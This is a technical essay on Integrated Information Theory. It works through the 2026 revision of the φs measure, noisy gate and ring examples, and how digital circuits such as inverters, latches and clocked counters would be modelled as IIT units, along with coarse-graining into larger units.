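Differentiation is 0 if the selected state is certain, 1 ibit if its probability is ½, and 2 ibits if its probability is ¼. The 2023 intrinsic information still selects *e* and *c*, but it is now called intrinsic specification. The new φs is the smallest of six numbers: differentiation, specification and the loss at the weakest cut, each calculated once for causes and once for effects.

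The selected effect of an error-free system is certain, so its effect differentiation and φs are both zero. φs drops from 2 ibits to 0 for the copying pair, and from 0.415 to 0 for the OR/AND/XOR network in state 100. It is now zero for all three coin counters, so it no longer distinguishes them. Griffith's measures also give zero for the perfect copying pair, but because copying combines no information rather than because the gates are error-free.

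In state 100, the OR/AND/XOR network has 1 ibit of cause differentiation because it could have come from either of two states. It still can't have a positive φs, because its next state is certain. A system now needs several possible causes and several possible effects to have a positive φs, and so to exist in IIT's sense. In 2023, having more than one possible cause only lowered the score.

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi describe their reason for the change as mainly conceptual, and they don't cite an experiment that the 2023 formula got wrong. Their argument also fits awkwardly with the rest of the theory. IIT has always treated what a gate would do in states it never enters as part of what the gate is, and specification still compares the selected state with an average over every state an experimenter could impose. If imposed states aren't real alternatives for the system, it is unclear why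 they should count equally in that average. A defender could say that one measure concerns what the mechanism would do and the other concerns what is open to the system now. That defence is consistent, but it requires two notions of an alternative.

### Noisy COPY gates

Suppose a single unit copies its own state correctly with probability p. As p increases, the unit's differentiation, −log₂ p, falls and its specification, p × log₂(2p), rises. The two are equal at p = 0.744, where φs reaches its maximum of 0.427 ibits. φs is zero if the unit is perfectly random (p = 0.5) or perfectly reliable (p = 1).

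Hand calculation gives a similar result for two gates that copy each other. If each gate copies correctly with probability p and both are ON, they both stay ON with probability p². Cutting both connections lowers that probability to ¼, so the 2023 value of φs is 2p² log₂(2p). The revision caps this at the pair's differentiation, −2 log₂ p.

| Reliability of each gate | 2023 φs (ibits) | Differentiation (ibits) | 2026 φs (ibits) |
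|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 1.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ | Almost 2 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The revised φs peaks at 0.747 ibits, when each gate gives the correct output about 77% of the time. Above that point, φs falls as the gates become more reliable, which matters for digital hardware because its designers work hard to suppress errors.

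When errors are rare, the revised 2026 φs is roughly proportional to the error rate. Suppose each gate errs once in 10¹⁵ steps, and then one develops a fault that makes it err once in 100 steps. The 2023 φs roughly halves, as in the earlier example of unequal gates. The 2026 φs rises from 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.0145, about five trillion times its previous value.

Under the theory, a pair of gates with a tiny φs can still be conscious. Each gate alone scores zero, so the pair is a complex even at 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ ibits. How much consciousness it has depends on Φ, but Mayner, Marshall and Tononi revised only φs. If the formulas for Φ stay as they were in 2023, a pair that errs once in 10¹⁵ steps has almost the same Φ as before, while a pair that never errs isn't a complex and has none. The theory would then make a large difference in consciousness depend on an error that might not happen in the lifetime of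 the hardware. Applying a similar cap to the components of Φ would remove this jump, but it would also change the Φ of every system whose parts are nearly deterministic.

### Larger systems

A larger system can have many alternatives and still strongly favour one of them. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi consider *n* units that go to one particular state with probability p and are equally likely to go to any of the others. For each size, some value of p balances differentiation and specification. Solving their equations for a few sizes gives:

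| Units | Best p | Intrinsic information (ibits) | Selected state compared with each alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.744 | 0.427 | 3 times as likely |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 7 times as likely |
| 10 | 1/4 | 2 | 341 times as likely |
| 27 | 1/8 | 3 | 19 million times as likely |

With 27 units, the system usually fails to reach its selected state, but that state is still far more likely than any other. Large systems can therefore have high intrinsic information despite noise.

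The example breaks IIT's product rule for any system of more than one unit. If units err independently, a state with one error is much more likely than a state with ten, so the alternatives can't all be equally likely. With independent units, only the last column would change. The first three still hold because the formulas use only the selected state's probability and its average over all starting states. Ten independent units that each copy correctly 87% of the time reach the correct joint state a quarter of the time and have 2 ibits of intrinsic information.

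Mayner, Marshall and Tononi also reanalysed a six-unit network from the 2023 paper. Its units follow an S-shaped response curve, and a parameter K sets the curve's steepness. When all six units are ON, each stays ON at the next step with a probability of 0.98 at K = 4, the value in the original paper. The researchers varied K and found that the whole network is a complex when K is above about 0.775 (a probability of 0.68). Below that, it splits into pairs. The new requirement doesn't cause this split, because differentiation limits φs only when K is above about 2.84 (a probability of 0.94). At K = 4, the revision therefore lowers φs but doesn't break up the complex.

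For this network, the revision changes a score but not the boundary of the conscious system. In other networks it could change the boundary too, because φs determines which of several overlapping candidates is selected, as the noisy AND-like pair mentioned earlier shows.

### Networks that make the same predictions

In October 2026, Tanabe used noisy copying networks to ask whether predictions about a system's next state determine its φs. In these networks, every unit copies exactly one unit, and exactly one unit copies it. The networks have the same number of units, with the same reliability, and differ only in their wiring. If all the units are ON, the wiring doesn't affect predictions about the next state, because every unit copies a unit that is ON.

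Tanabe calculated φs for all six ways to wire three units, with a reliability of 0.75:

| Wiring | Number of such networks | φs of all three units (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies itself | 1 | 0 |
| Two units copy each other and one copies itself | 3 | 0 |
| All three form a ring | 2 | 0.494 |

In the networks with a copying pair, the pair alone has a φs of 0.658, so part of the network is integrated even though the three units together have a φs of zero.

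All six networks have the same next-state probabilities, and therefore the same expected free energy, 0.566 bits. Expected free energy measures how far a predicted future is from a preferred one. It comes from active inference, an approach that models brains as predicting and acting on the world. Here, Tanabe made every next state equally preferred. Because φs differs among these networks, it can't be calculated from their expected free energy alone, or even from the full list of next-state probabilities.

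The result covers only the all-ON and all-OFF states. If only one unit is ON, the ON state moves to the next unit in a ring but stays in place in a network of units that copy themselves, so the predictions differ. A richer active inference model could represent the wiring, so Tanabe doesn't claim that active inference ignores it.

Tanabe also derives an exact formula for a ring of *n* noisy copying units with reliability η:

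φs = min{2ηⁿ log₂(2η), −n log₂ η}.

The expression on the left is the loss at the weakest cut, and the expression on the right is differentiation. For two units, the formula matches the hand calculation for the copying pair. Tanabe checked it with PyPhi at 101 levels of reliability for rings of two and three units, and at selected levels for four and five. The best reliability rises with the size of the ring:

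| Units in the ring | Best reliability | Highest φs (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.772 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.827 | 0.822 |
| 5 | 0.884 | 0.888 |
| 10 | 0.937 | 0.943 |

As the ring grows, its highest φs approaches 1 ibit but never reaches it. In a very large ring, at the error rate that maximizes φs, each gate rarely errs, but the chance that all of them are right in the same step is about one half. Nearly perfect gates can therefore form a ring with a φs close to 1 ibit if there are enough of them, which means about 700 trillion gates at an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵.

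Smaller rings of reliable gates lose most of their φs under Tanabe's formula. For a ring of six units that are each right about 98% of the time, Albantakis and colleagues gave a φs of 1.74 ibits, while Tanabe's formula gives about 0.16. Both versions of the theory are in use, so a φs value means little unless the paper names the version. Mayeux's proof, also from October 2026, follows the 2023 definitions, and under the revision none of those XOR rings would be a complex.

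### What kind of randomness counts

Thermal noise, the random jostling of electrons, can make a real gate err. Whether this gives the gate alternatives in IIT's sense depends on where the model places the source of the noise.

Suppose units A and B copy each other, each correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are part of how the gates respond, φs is 0.30. If the errors instead come from two random units, N and M, φs is zero. In this version, A takes the opposite of B's value when N is ON, and B takes the opposite of A's value when M is ON. When A and B are the candidate system, N and M are background units, and the effect calculation holds them at their present states, which leaves A and B with no errors. Adding N and M to the candidate system doesn't raise φs, because nothing in the system acts on them.

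Under these formulas, noise within a single step counts only if it doesn't come from another unit in the model. IIT's ideal model includes the smallest physical units, so it would include whatever disturbs the electrons. At that scale, thermal noise would then not give a gate any alternative states unless the smallest units themselves behave randomly.

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi suggest that such randomness may come from quantum mechanics, especially as described by collapse models. In these models, a quantum system with several possible outcomes settles on one. They acknowledge that physicists and philosophers still disagree about how to interpret these models. Some other interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic.

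Mayner, Marshall and Tononi also argue that alternatives can appear when a modeller groups small units into larger ones, even if the small units are nearly deterministic. Many arrangements of the small units can count as the same state of the large unit but may lead to different results. The deterministic simulated neurons described earlier behaved this way when their voltage persisted between steps. The surroundings can also change during a large unit's time step, making its next state less certain. Thermal noise could therefore matter for a large unit even if it doesn't matter for the smallest ones. In this context they mention brains, which seem to operate between rigid order and randomness. The emphasis was different in 2023, when nearly deterministic neurons seemed to be an advantage.

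Under IIT, a group of parts counts as a large unit only if it has a higher φs than any smaller system within it. If the parts are exactly deterministic, the group and every system within it have a φs of zero, so the group can't meet this condition. On a strict reading, grouping can amplify a small amount of randomness but can't make a large unit out of several perfectly deterministic parts. Whether a brain has large units may then depend on whether physics is random at the smallest scale, which brain experiments are unlikely to settle.

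Software usually gets its random numbers from a fixed rule that calculates each number from the one before. These pseudo-random numbers look random, but the generator's present state determines all of them. If the model includes the memory that holds this state, every row of the table still has a single 1. So when a program simulates noisy neurons this way, each state of the computer's circuits has only one possible next state, however unpredictable the simulated neurons seem.

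If a physical source of randomness replaces the generator, the program's response to a random number already in memory is still as fixed as A's response to N, because that number is part of the hardware's present state. New random numbers from the physical source could make a difference if they arrived during the longer time step of a large unit, because the present state would not determine them. Pseudo-random numbers arriving from outside the unit would not make this difference, because the generator's state at the start of the step determines them. Two computers could therefore run the same simulation, with results that no user could tell apart, and still differ in φs because of where their random numbers came from.

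## Transistors, gates and clocks as units

Applying IIT to a computer first requires describing its circuits as units, states and time steps. IIT's published examples usually start with that description already made. The diagrams in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, for instance, show each logic gate as a single node in a neural circuit and leave out the electronics. The circuit models below come from textbook electronics and the φs values from hand calculation with the 2023 formulas, not from a published analysis of a chip.

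### From switches to gates

A transistor in a digital chip is a switch between two wires, and the voltage on a third wire turns it on or off. An n-type transistor conducts when this voltage is high, and a p-type when it is low.

An inverter, or NOT gate, has one p-type transistor and one n-type transistor. The p-type transistor sits between the power supply and the output wire, the n-type transistor sits between the output wire and ground, and the input voltage controls both. If the input is low, only the p-type transistor conducts, and current from the supply charges the output wire. If the input is high, only the n-type transistor conducts, and the wire discharges to ground.

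A NAND gate outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. It has two p-type transistors side by side, so either can connect the output to the supply, and two n-type transistors in a row, so both must conduct to connect it to ground:

| Inputs now | Path to supply | Path to ground | Output next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Yes | No | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Yes | No | 1 |
| 0, 1 | Yes | No | 1 |
| 1, 1 | No | Yes | 0 |

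### The transistor or the wire

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, suggest transistors as the elements to start from when analysing a computer. A transistor does have two usable states, conducting and blocking. But if the two transistors in an inverter are separate units, IIT needs to know what the output wire does in all four of their joint states:

| p-type transistor | n-type transistor | Output wire next |
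|---|---|---|
| Conducting | Blocking | 1 |
| Blocking | Conducting | 0 |
| Blocking | Blocking | Whatever it was before |
| Conducting | Conducting | Somewhere between 0 and 1 |

The third row depends on the charge left on the output wire, which the transistors' states don't include. The fourth depends on which transistor is stronger. A single input wire controls both transistors, so an experimenter would have to cut it to hold them in the states in either row.

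The output wire makes a better unit than a transistor. An experimenter can set its voltage with a probe, and the wire stores charge, so its state carries over to the next step. The transistors that drive the wire are its mechanism. IIT papers treat a wire together with these transistors as a gate, so an inverter and a NAND gate are each one unit.

Even this model omits the charge stored on the short wire between a NAND gate's two n-type transistors. That charge slightly affects how fast the output switches but not the value it settles on, so the modeller can ignore it if the time step is long enough.

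### Cutting voltages into 0 and 1

Suppose the supply is 1 volt, and an inverter outputs 1 volt for any input below 0.4 volts and 0 volts for any input above 0.6. In between, the output falls steadily from 1 to 0. (Real inverters have a smoother curve of the same general shape.)

This response avoids the problem with the leaking capacitor, whose ON state covered voltages that led to different outcomes. The inverter responds to 0.05 volts exactly as it does to 0.35, so the state "0" can cover both without omitting a difference that affects the next step. For the same reason, how an experimenter weights the voltages within that range doesn't matter.

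Between 0.4 and 0.6 volts, each inverter multiplies the distance from 0.5 by five. A chain of inverters therefore turns an unclear voltage into a clear one:

| Input (volts) | After 1 inverter | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.499 | 0.505 | 0.475 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No two real gates switch at exactly the same voltage. If one switches at 0.48 volts and another at 0.52, a wire at 0.5 volts counts as 1 for the first gate and 0 for the second, so a single two-state unit can't describe the wire. A wire passes through this range whenever it changes state. The shortest time step that gives unambiguous binary states is therefore about one gate delay, the time a gate takes to respond. In a modern chip, this is on the order of ten picoseconds.

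Describing digital circuits as having discrete states is much better justified than describing neurons that way, because engineers designed the circuits to have such states. This doesn't settle the dispute with IIT's critics, because the theory also requires comparing finer descriptions, and at timescales shorter than the gate delay a chip's voltages are as continuous as other physical quantities.

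### Two inverters in a loop

If inverters A and B each take the other's output as input, they can store one bit. Each holds the other's output steady, either with A at 1 and B at 0 or with A at 0 and B at 1. Most of the fast memory inside processors consists of such pairs.

The states 00 and 11 are harder to model. If both gates respond after exactly one step, the pair alternates between 00 and 11 forever. In a real pair, both voltages soon end up near the middle, and then a tiny difference or a little noise tips the pair into 10 or 01.

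| A, B now | One gate delay later, by the gates' rules | After settling, in a balanced real pair |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 11 | 10 or 01, probability ½ each |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 11 | 00 | 10 or 01, probability ½ each |

The settled table breaks the product rule because A and B always end up opposite. The other table satisfies the rule but has two incorrect rows. Shorter time steps don't help while each wire has only two states, because the voltages are in the middle range until they settle. Merging the pair into one stored bit doesn't help either, because IIT's test for merging requires an acceptable table for the parts. This very common computer component therefore has no table with one bit per wire that is both accurate and usable.

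Under the idealised gate-delay table, a pair in state 10 has a φs of 2 ibits, for the same reason as two gates that copy each other. Nothing else acts on the pair while it stores its bit, so it is a complex. A 32-megabyte memory made of these cells would contain about 268 million minimal conscious systems by the 2023 formulas, and none by the 2026 revision if the cells never erred. Tononi and Koch accept a similar conclusion for a light sensor connected to a memory element, which they think could have a trace of experience.

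### A counter at two time steps

A latch is a memory cell with a switch at its input. It follows its input while the switch is on and holds its value while the switch is off. A flip-flop consists of two latches in a row. The first follows the input while the clock signal is low, and the second follows the first while the clock is high. The output therefore changes only when the clock rises.

The Gray-code counter from earlier can be built from two flip-flops and an inverter. The first flip-flop consists of latches P and A, the second of latches R and B, and N is the inverter. A and B hold the count. At the gate delay, with each latch simplified to one unit, the rules are:

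| Unit | Next state if the clock is 0 | Next state if the clock is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| N | NOT A | NOT A |
| P | B | P |
| R | N | R |
| A | A | P |
| B | B | R |

The clock also needs units of its own. Its signal stays low for several steps and then high for several steps, so a single two-state unit couldn't record when the next change is due. A ring of three inverters can. If the ring starts in any state except 000 or 111, each wire is low for three steps and then high for three, so one of the wires can serve as the clock signal.

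Here is one tick, from count 01 to count 11:

| Step | Clock | N | P | R | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the clock's three inverters, the model has eight units and 256 states, so its state-by-state table has 65,536 entries. If the time step is a whole clock period instead, only the two flip-flops remain:

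| A, B now | 00 next | 10 next | 01 next | 11 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The inverter is now part of the second flip-flop's update rule, "take the opposite of A". The table leaves out the clock because it does the same thing in every step. The table is valid only while the clock keeps running, and many chips save power by stopping the clock to circuits that are idle. For those circuits, the modeller has to add a unit for the signal that stops the clock.

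The table also depends on when in the clock period the experimenter sets A and B. It is correct if they do so just after the clock goes low. If they do so just after the clock goes high, P and R overwrite both values one gate delay later, so every row is the same and the flip-flops seem to have no effect on each other. P and R hold the next count just after the clock goes high, so the experimenter would have to set those latches instead.

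Engineers who test chips already do something close to IIT's interventions. Many chips include extra wiring, called a scan chain, that lets an engineer load any pattern into the flip-flops, run the clock for one tick and read out the result. Each test fills in one row of a clock-period table. The table for a chip with a million flip-flops has 2^1,000,000 rows, so engineers test only a tiny sample of them.

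### Holding the clock still

At the clock period, A and B influence each other, and the pair has a φs of 2 ibits. The result is quite different at the gate delay.

Nothing in the counter acts on the clock, so no integrated system can include both the clock and counter units. The clock is background, and the analyst holds it at its present state to calculate effects. When the clock is low, flip-flops A and B each copy only their own state. B still acts on P, and A acts on R through N, but P and R affect no other unit. No loop connects the two flip-flops during that step, so every group of two or more counter units has a φs of zero.

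For causes, the analyst infers the clock's previous state, which the present states of its three inverters reveal. This gives:

| Clock one step ago | Clock now | Complexes in the counter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A and B separately, φs 1 each |
| 0 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 1 | P and R separately, φs 1 each |
| 1 | 0 | None |

The counter never forms a single complex at this time step, although it counts correctly throughout. The most integrated part of the circuit is its clock, a ring of three inverters with a φs of 2 ibits, the same as a ring of three COPY gates.

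Both tables correctly describe the same hardware, so whether the counter is one system depends on whether IIT's rules for larger units allow a flip-flop to count as one unit over a whole clock period. The next section covers those rules. They also have to allow the background, which includes the clock, to change during a step, because holding the clock in its present state for a whole period would stop the counter.

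### Power, shared noise and two-way switches

Gates depend on the power supply and also affect it. With the power off, they cannot drive their outputs, and with it on, they follow their rules, so the supply seems to be a background condition, much like the brain's blood supply. But when many gates switch at once, they draw a surge of current that briefly lowers the voltage for their neighbours, sometimes within the same time step.

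Suppose such dips make gates A and B err together in 1% of steps:

| | Both right | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual probability | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Product rule | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The product rule underestimates the chance of a joint error by a factor of 100. The modeller can fix this by adding a unit for the supply's condition, as with two displays that share a coin toss. But if the gates' own switching causes the supply to dip, this unit both affects the gates and responds to them. It could then link parts of a chip that no signal wire connects.

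Even rare dips in the supply voltage could link gates, because IIT gives equal weight to every state an experimenter could impose, including states in which an unusual number of gates switch together. The link exists if any of these states could change another gate's output. Engineers use wide supply wires and capacitors to prevent this. If they succeed for every possible state, the link disappears from the table of 0s and 1s, although the voltages still influence each other slightly.

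Some transistors connect two wires without fixing which one drives the other. Suppose one wire is at 1 volt, the other is at 0, and neither has another source of current. When the transistor turns on, the wires share their charge. If the wire at 1 volt has nine times the other's capacity to store charge, both end up at 0.9 volts. If the higher-capacity wire starts at 0 instead, both end up at 0.1. The higher-capacity wire therefore acts on the other, and the modeller can draw a one-way arrow between them. If their capacities are equal, both wires end up at 0.5 volts, which some gates may treat as 1 and others as 0. A circuit diagram that shows only the connections doesn't distinguish these cases.

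### Error rates and verification

At room temperature, the random motion of electrons makes the voltage on a very small wire, with a capacitance of one femtofarad, fluctuate by about 2 millivolts. The inverter described earlier tolerates 400 millivolts, 200 times as much, so this noise almost never flips a bit.

Stray particles from cosmic rays and the chip's packaging are a more common cause of flipped bits. Engineers often quote rates of 100 to 1,000 flips per billion hours for a million bits of on-chip memory. At the higher rate, a single cell would flip about once in 114 million years, or with a probability of roughly 10⁻²⁵ per clock tick at 3 gigahertz. A 32-megabyte memory would have a flip about every five months, and error-correcting circuits repair most of these. Rates vary with the design, altitude and age of the chip. Testing one cell repeatedly could not measure so small a probability,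 so the modeller has to estimate it from many cells or treat it as zero. Under the 2026 formula for φs, whether the cell counts as a complex depends on that choice.

Manufacturers also check that chips do what their designers intended, and Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) describe two stages of this process in *The case for neurons*. Before manufacture, functional verification uses simulation and formal proof to check that the design will carry out the specified computation. Post-silicon verification then tests the finished chip. Engineers must also control leakage current, which includes electrons tunnelling through the thin insulating layer in a transistor.

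Kleiner and Ludwig use these facts to prove a conditional theorem. They call consciousness "dynamically relevant" if a conscious system's states develop differently over time from what a theory without consciousness, such as ordinary physics, would predict. Verification ensures that a chip follows the specified computation whatever happens at lower levels. They conclude that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems that run on verified chips can't be conscious. It would also follow that consciousness doesn't cause such a system's reports of being conscious.

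They argue that consciousness is dynamically relevant, but don't claim to have shown it. Their main argument is that experiments on consciousness rely on reports and brain recordings, which could hardly be evidence if consciousness made no difference to them. They think rare errors are unlikely to let consciousness affect the chip, because errors are mostly random and the effects of consciousness should be systematic. The obstacle is that engineers have forced the chip to follow a formal specification that doesn't include consciousness, so the theorem doesn't imply that deterministic systems can't be conscious.

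The theorem doesn't carry over easily to IIT. Kleiner and Ludwig think that consciousness is dynamically relevant in IIT's philosophy but not in its mathematics, because the formulas take a system's transitions as given. They suggest revising the mathematics, but their proof also assumes that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on facts at the level of the computation or above. This assumption is false under IIT, since two circuits can carry out the same computation and differ in φs.

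Verification still helps someone build an IIT table, because it is evidence that a finished chip follows its design. Marshall and colleagues argue that getting the table is not a major obstacle for artificial systems, since a modeller can derive it from the architecture and update rules. That is reasonable for the states a chip normally enters. However, the specification that Kleiner and Ludwig describe lists a processor's instructions and their results, and many different circuits can meet it. An IIT table must give the transitions of the actual gates, including those from states that no program produces, and verification may never have checked these.

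### Few inputs, modular layout and neuromorphic chips

Tononi and Koch suspect that a computer would divide into many tiny complexes with low Φ, because each part of a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs. They also expect the strongest causal power to occur at the fast time scale of the clock. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) likewise describes this as a hypothesis.

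Koch has since put it more firmly in Scientific American's *Will Machines Ever Become Conscious?*, where he writes that the theory indicates a minute Φ for computers at the level of transistors, wires and diodes, but he gives no calculation. In *What Does It 'Feel' Like to Be a Chatbot?*, also in Scientific American, he compares a transistor, whose output goes to a handful of others, with a cortical neuron, which connects with tens of thousands.

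Mayeux's XOR rings have only three inputs per unit and still reach a very high Φ by the 2023 definitions, so few inputs per unit can't be the whole explanation for low Φ in computers. An engineer could build such a ring from flip-flops with XOR circuits between them, and the hardware's transition probabilities over one clock period would match those of the ring. With a time step of one gate delay, the hardware would split into smaller systems, as the counter does. The case against conscious computers therefore has to rest on how the gates are arranged and on which time step is the right one to use.

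Albantakis and Tononi emphasise how a computer's parts are arranged. They note that digital computers do contain feedback, but they expect that the modular layout engineers prefer will split a computer into many parts without much causal structure. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) analyses the closest published model to a computer, a small simulated machine made of two-state units, which a later section examines.

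Nobody has published a complete transition table, a search for complexes, or a value of φs or Φ for a real chip at the level of transistors, gates or flip-flops. The claim that today's processors are not conscious is an extrapolation from small models and general features of circuit design.

The same is true of the claim that neuromorphic chips, whose layout imitates the nervous system, might do better. Koch thinks that a neuromorphic computer could in principle be as conscious as a person, and mentions Intel's Loihi 2 as a small prototype. In November 2025, Marshall and colleagues proposed modeling a neuromorphic computer, possibly using the European BrainScaleS system, and programming it to imitate a small target network. They would then check whether it forms one large complex and whether its causal structure resembles the target's. They also want to add controlled randomness to both systems.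 The calculation would be harder than for an ordinary computer, whose bottlenecks allow shortcuts.

Loihi 2 is digital, and each of its cores uses the same circuits to update many simulated neurons in turn, so its physical wiring doesn't match the network it simulates. BrainScaleS gives each neuron its own analogue circuit, which is closer to what IIT's proponents have in mind. But the voltage in such a circuit, like the capacitor's, varies continuously and leaks away between impulses. It doesn't divide cleanly into 0 and 1, which makes BrainScaleS harder than Loihi 2 to describe with a table of two-state units.

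## Grouping small units into larger ones

An engineer can describe one chip as transistors, gates, flip-flops or processor blocks, and each description has its own table of transition probabilities. According to IIT, the system exists for itself in the description with the highest φs, and the others are useful only to people studying it from outside. Albantakis and colleagues apply the same rule to brains, where the possible units range from cortical regions down to atoms, and the time steps from minutes to microseconds.

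The winning scale affects what the theory predicts about experience. Marshall and colleagues suppose that the brain's units are minicolumns (narrow columns of neurons in the cortex) with a time step of about 30 milliseconds. In that case, if some neurons fired slightly earlier or later but every minicolumn kept the same ON or OFF state, the person's experience would not change, even if the rest of the brain responded differently.

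### Averages and black boxes

Coarse-graining defines a large unit's state by how many of its small units are ON, regardless of which ones. For example, suppose A and B are AND gates that both read C and D, while C and D are AND gates that both read A and B. Grouping A and B gives a large unit α that is ON when both are ON and OFF otherwise. Grouping C and D in the same way gives β. Then α copies β and β copies α, so the four AND gates become two COPY gates.

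In 2013, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi used groupings like this to argue that a larger scale can have more causal power than the scale beneath it. They measured causal power using effective information, described earlier. Grouping increased it when the small units were noisy or when many of their states led to the same outcome.

Averaging works badly for circuits whose parts do different jobs. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2016), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, therefore added a second method, black-boxing, which defines a large unit's state by the state of one output unit after several time steps and ignores the units hidden inside. Their simplest box contains two COPY gates that feed an XOR gate. The COPY gates take on the values of the box's two inputs after one step. After the second step, the XOR gate is ON if those inputs differed and OFF if they matched.

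From outside, the box is an XOR gate with a time step twice as long. Three such boxes that take each other's outputs as inputs had a Φ of 1.875 under IIT 3.0, while the nine gates treated as separate units had 0.25.

A larger example started from 55 NOR gates, which output 1 only if all their inputs are 0. Three NOR gates can make an AND gate, and two can make an OR gate. Three of these ANDs feeding one OR make a MAJORITY gate, which outputs 1 if at least two of its three inputs are 1. The same hardware therefore has three natural descriptions:

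| Description | Units | Small steps per large step | Φ (IIT 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOR gates | 55 | 1 | 0.453 |
| AND and OR gates | 20 | 2 | 0.080 |
| MAJORITY gates | 5 | 4 | 2.333 |

Each of these values is a local peak, and the many other groupings the researchers tried had a Φ of zero. An engineer might find all three descriptions useful, but according to IIT, only the five MAJORITY gates could be the units of a conscious system. Hoel has since come to doubt the idea of picking a single scale, and he writes in The Intrinsic Perspective's *I figured out how to engineer emergence* that this feature of the 2013 theory bothered him.

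### When a group counts as one unit

*Intrinsic units*, which Marshall and colleagues released as a preprint in 2024 and published in April 2026, replaced these methods with a more general one. A large unit can now be defined as ON for any chosen set of its parts' states, or of their sequences of states over several steps. But the group of parts must be "maximally irreducible within", meaning that the parts, taken as a system, have a φs above zero and higher than that of any other system that could be built from them. A larger system that contains the group may have a higher φs.

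Albantakis and colleagues write that without such a test, one could "make something out of nothing" by declaring unconnected parts to be a unit. Marshall and colleagues illustrate this with four noisy units arranged in a square. Horizontal neighbours influence each other strongly, and the researchers vary the link between vertical neighbours. With no vertical link, a vertical pair has a φs of zero. With a very weak link, the pair has a φs of 0.005, but it still fails the test because each unit alone has 0.024. The pair passes only when the link is strong.

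The test is stricter than the one in the black-boxing paper, which required only the whole system to be integrated. The box with two COPY gates and an XOR gate now fails, because the XOR gate sends nothing back to the COPY gates inside the box. The 11 NOR gates that make up a MAJORITY gate fail for the same reason.

If each of a flip-flop's two latches is a unit, they can't be grouped into a larger unit, because the first latch drives the second but the second doesn't affect the first. The Gray-code counter from the previous section therefore can't become a two-unit system by merging the latches of each flip-flop, even though engineers treat flip-flops as single parts.

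### From the small table to the large one

Once a group has passed, the analyst derives its transition probabilities from those of the smallest units in four steps.

The analyst first discounts connections that don't belong to the large units being tested. To calculate the next state of one large unit, the analyst replaces the inputs to the small units inside all the other large units with noise, so that none of those large units can relay a third one's influence. The analyst then extends the probabilities from single small steps to whole sequences of steps.

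The third step averages out the background. The background starts in its actual state for effects, or in its inferred earlier states for causes. It can then change during the large step and pass signals along, but each background unit can do this for only one large unit. Finally, the analyst compresses the result into large states, weighting small sequences equally, as described earlier.

Under these rules, the counter's units might be grouped another way. While the clock is low, the output latch of each flip-flop copies its own state, so it could pass the test alone. The remaining latches could then carry signals between the two output latches as background. But the clock drives both flip-flops and can be assigned to only one large unit. The background latches assigned to the other large unit would then receive noise in place of the clock signal. No published example covers this case, so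 it is unclear how much φs would remain.

### Two noisy gates merged into one

The smallest example in *Intrinsic units* has two units, A and B, that behave roughly like AND gates. Each unit turns ON with probability 0.95 if both are ON, 0.06 if it is OFF and the other is ON, and *p* = 0.05 otherwise.

| A, B now | A ON next | B ON next | Both ON next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
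| 10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.0030 |
| 01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.0030 |
| 11 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |

Both units are OFF. Each will probably stay OFF whatever state the other is in, so cutting the links between them changes little, and the pair has a φs of only 0.005. But each unit alone has a φs of zero, so the pair passes the test and can become one unit.

There are 14 ways to define the merged unit's two states. By the 2023 formulas, the best definition makes it ON only if A and B are both ON. Since there is no background and only one time step, calculating its transition table takes only the last of the four steps. If the merged unit is OFF, it turns ON with probability 0.0028, the average of the first three rows. If it is ON, it turns OFF with probability 0.0975.

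The average probability of being OFF next is therefore 0.547. The cause score is the smaller of the two. Its selectivity is 0.9972 ÷ (0.9972 + 0.0975), or 0.911. Multiplying this by log₂(0.9972 ÷ 0.547) gives the published φs of 0.788. Merging the gates raises φs more than a hundredfold.

Part of the rise comes from resetting the weights to be equal at the larger scale, the problem raised earlier. Three of the four small states count as OFF, yet OFF and ON each get a weight of ½. If OFF instead keeps the ¾ carried up from the small units and ON keeps the ¼, the merged unit scores about 0.36. This is less than half of the published value but still far above 0.005, so the comparison has the same result without the reset.

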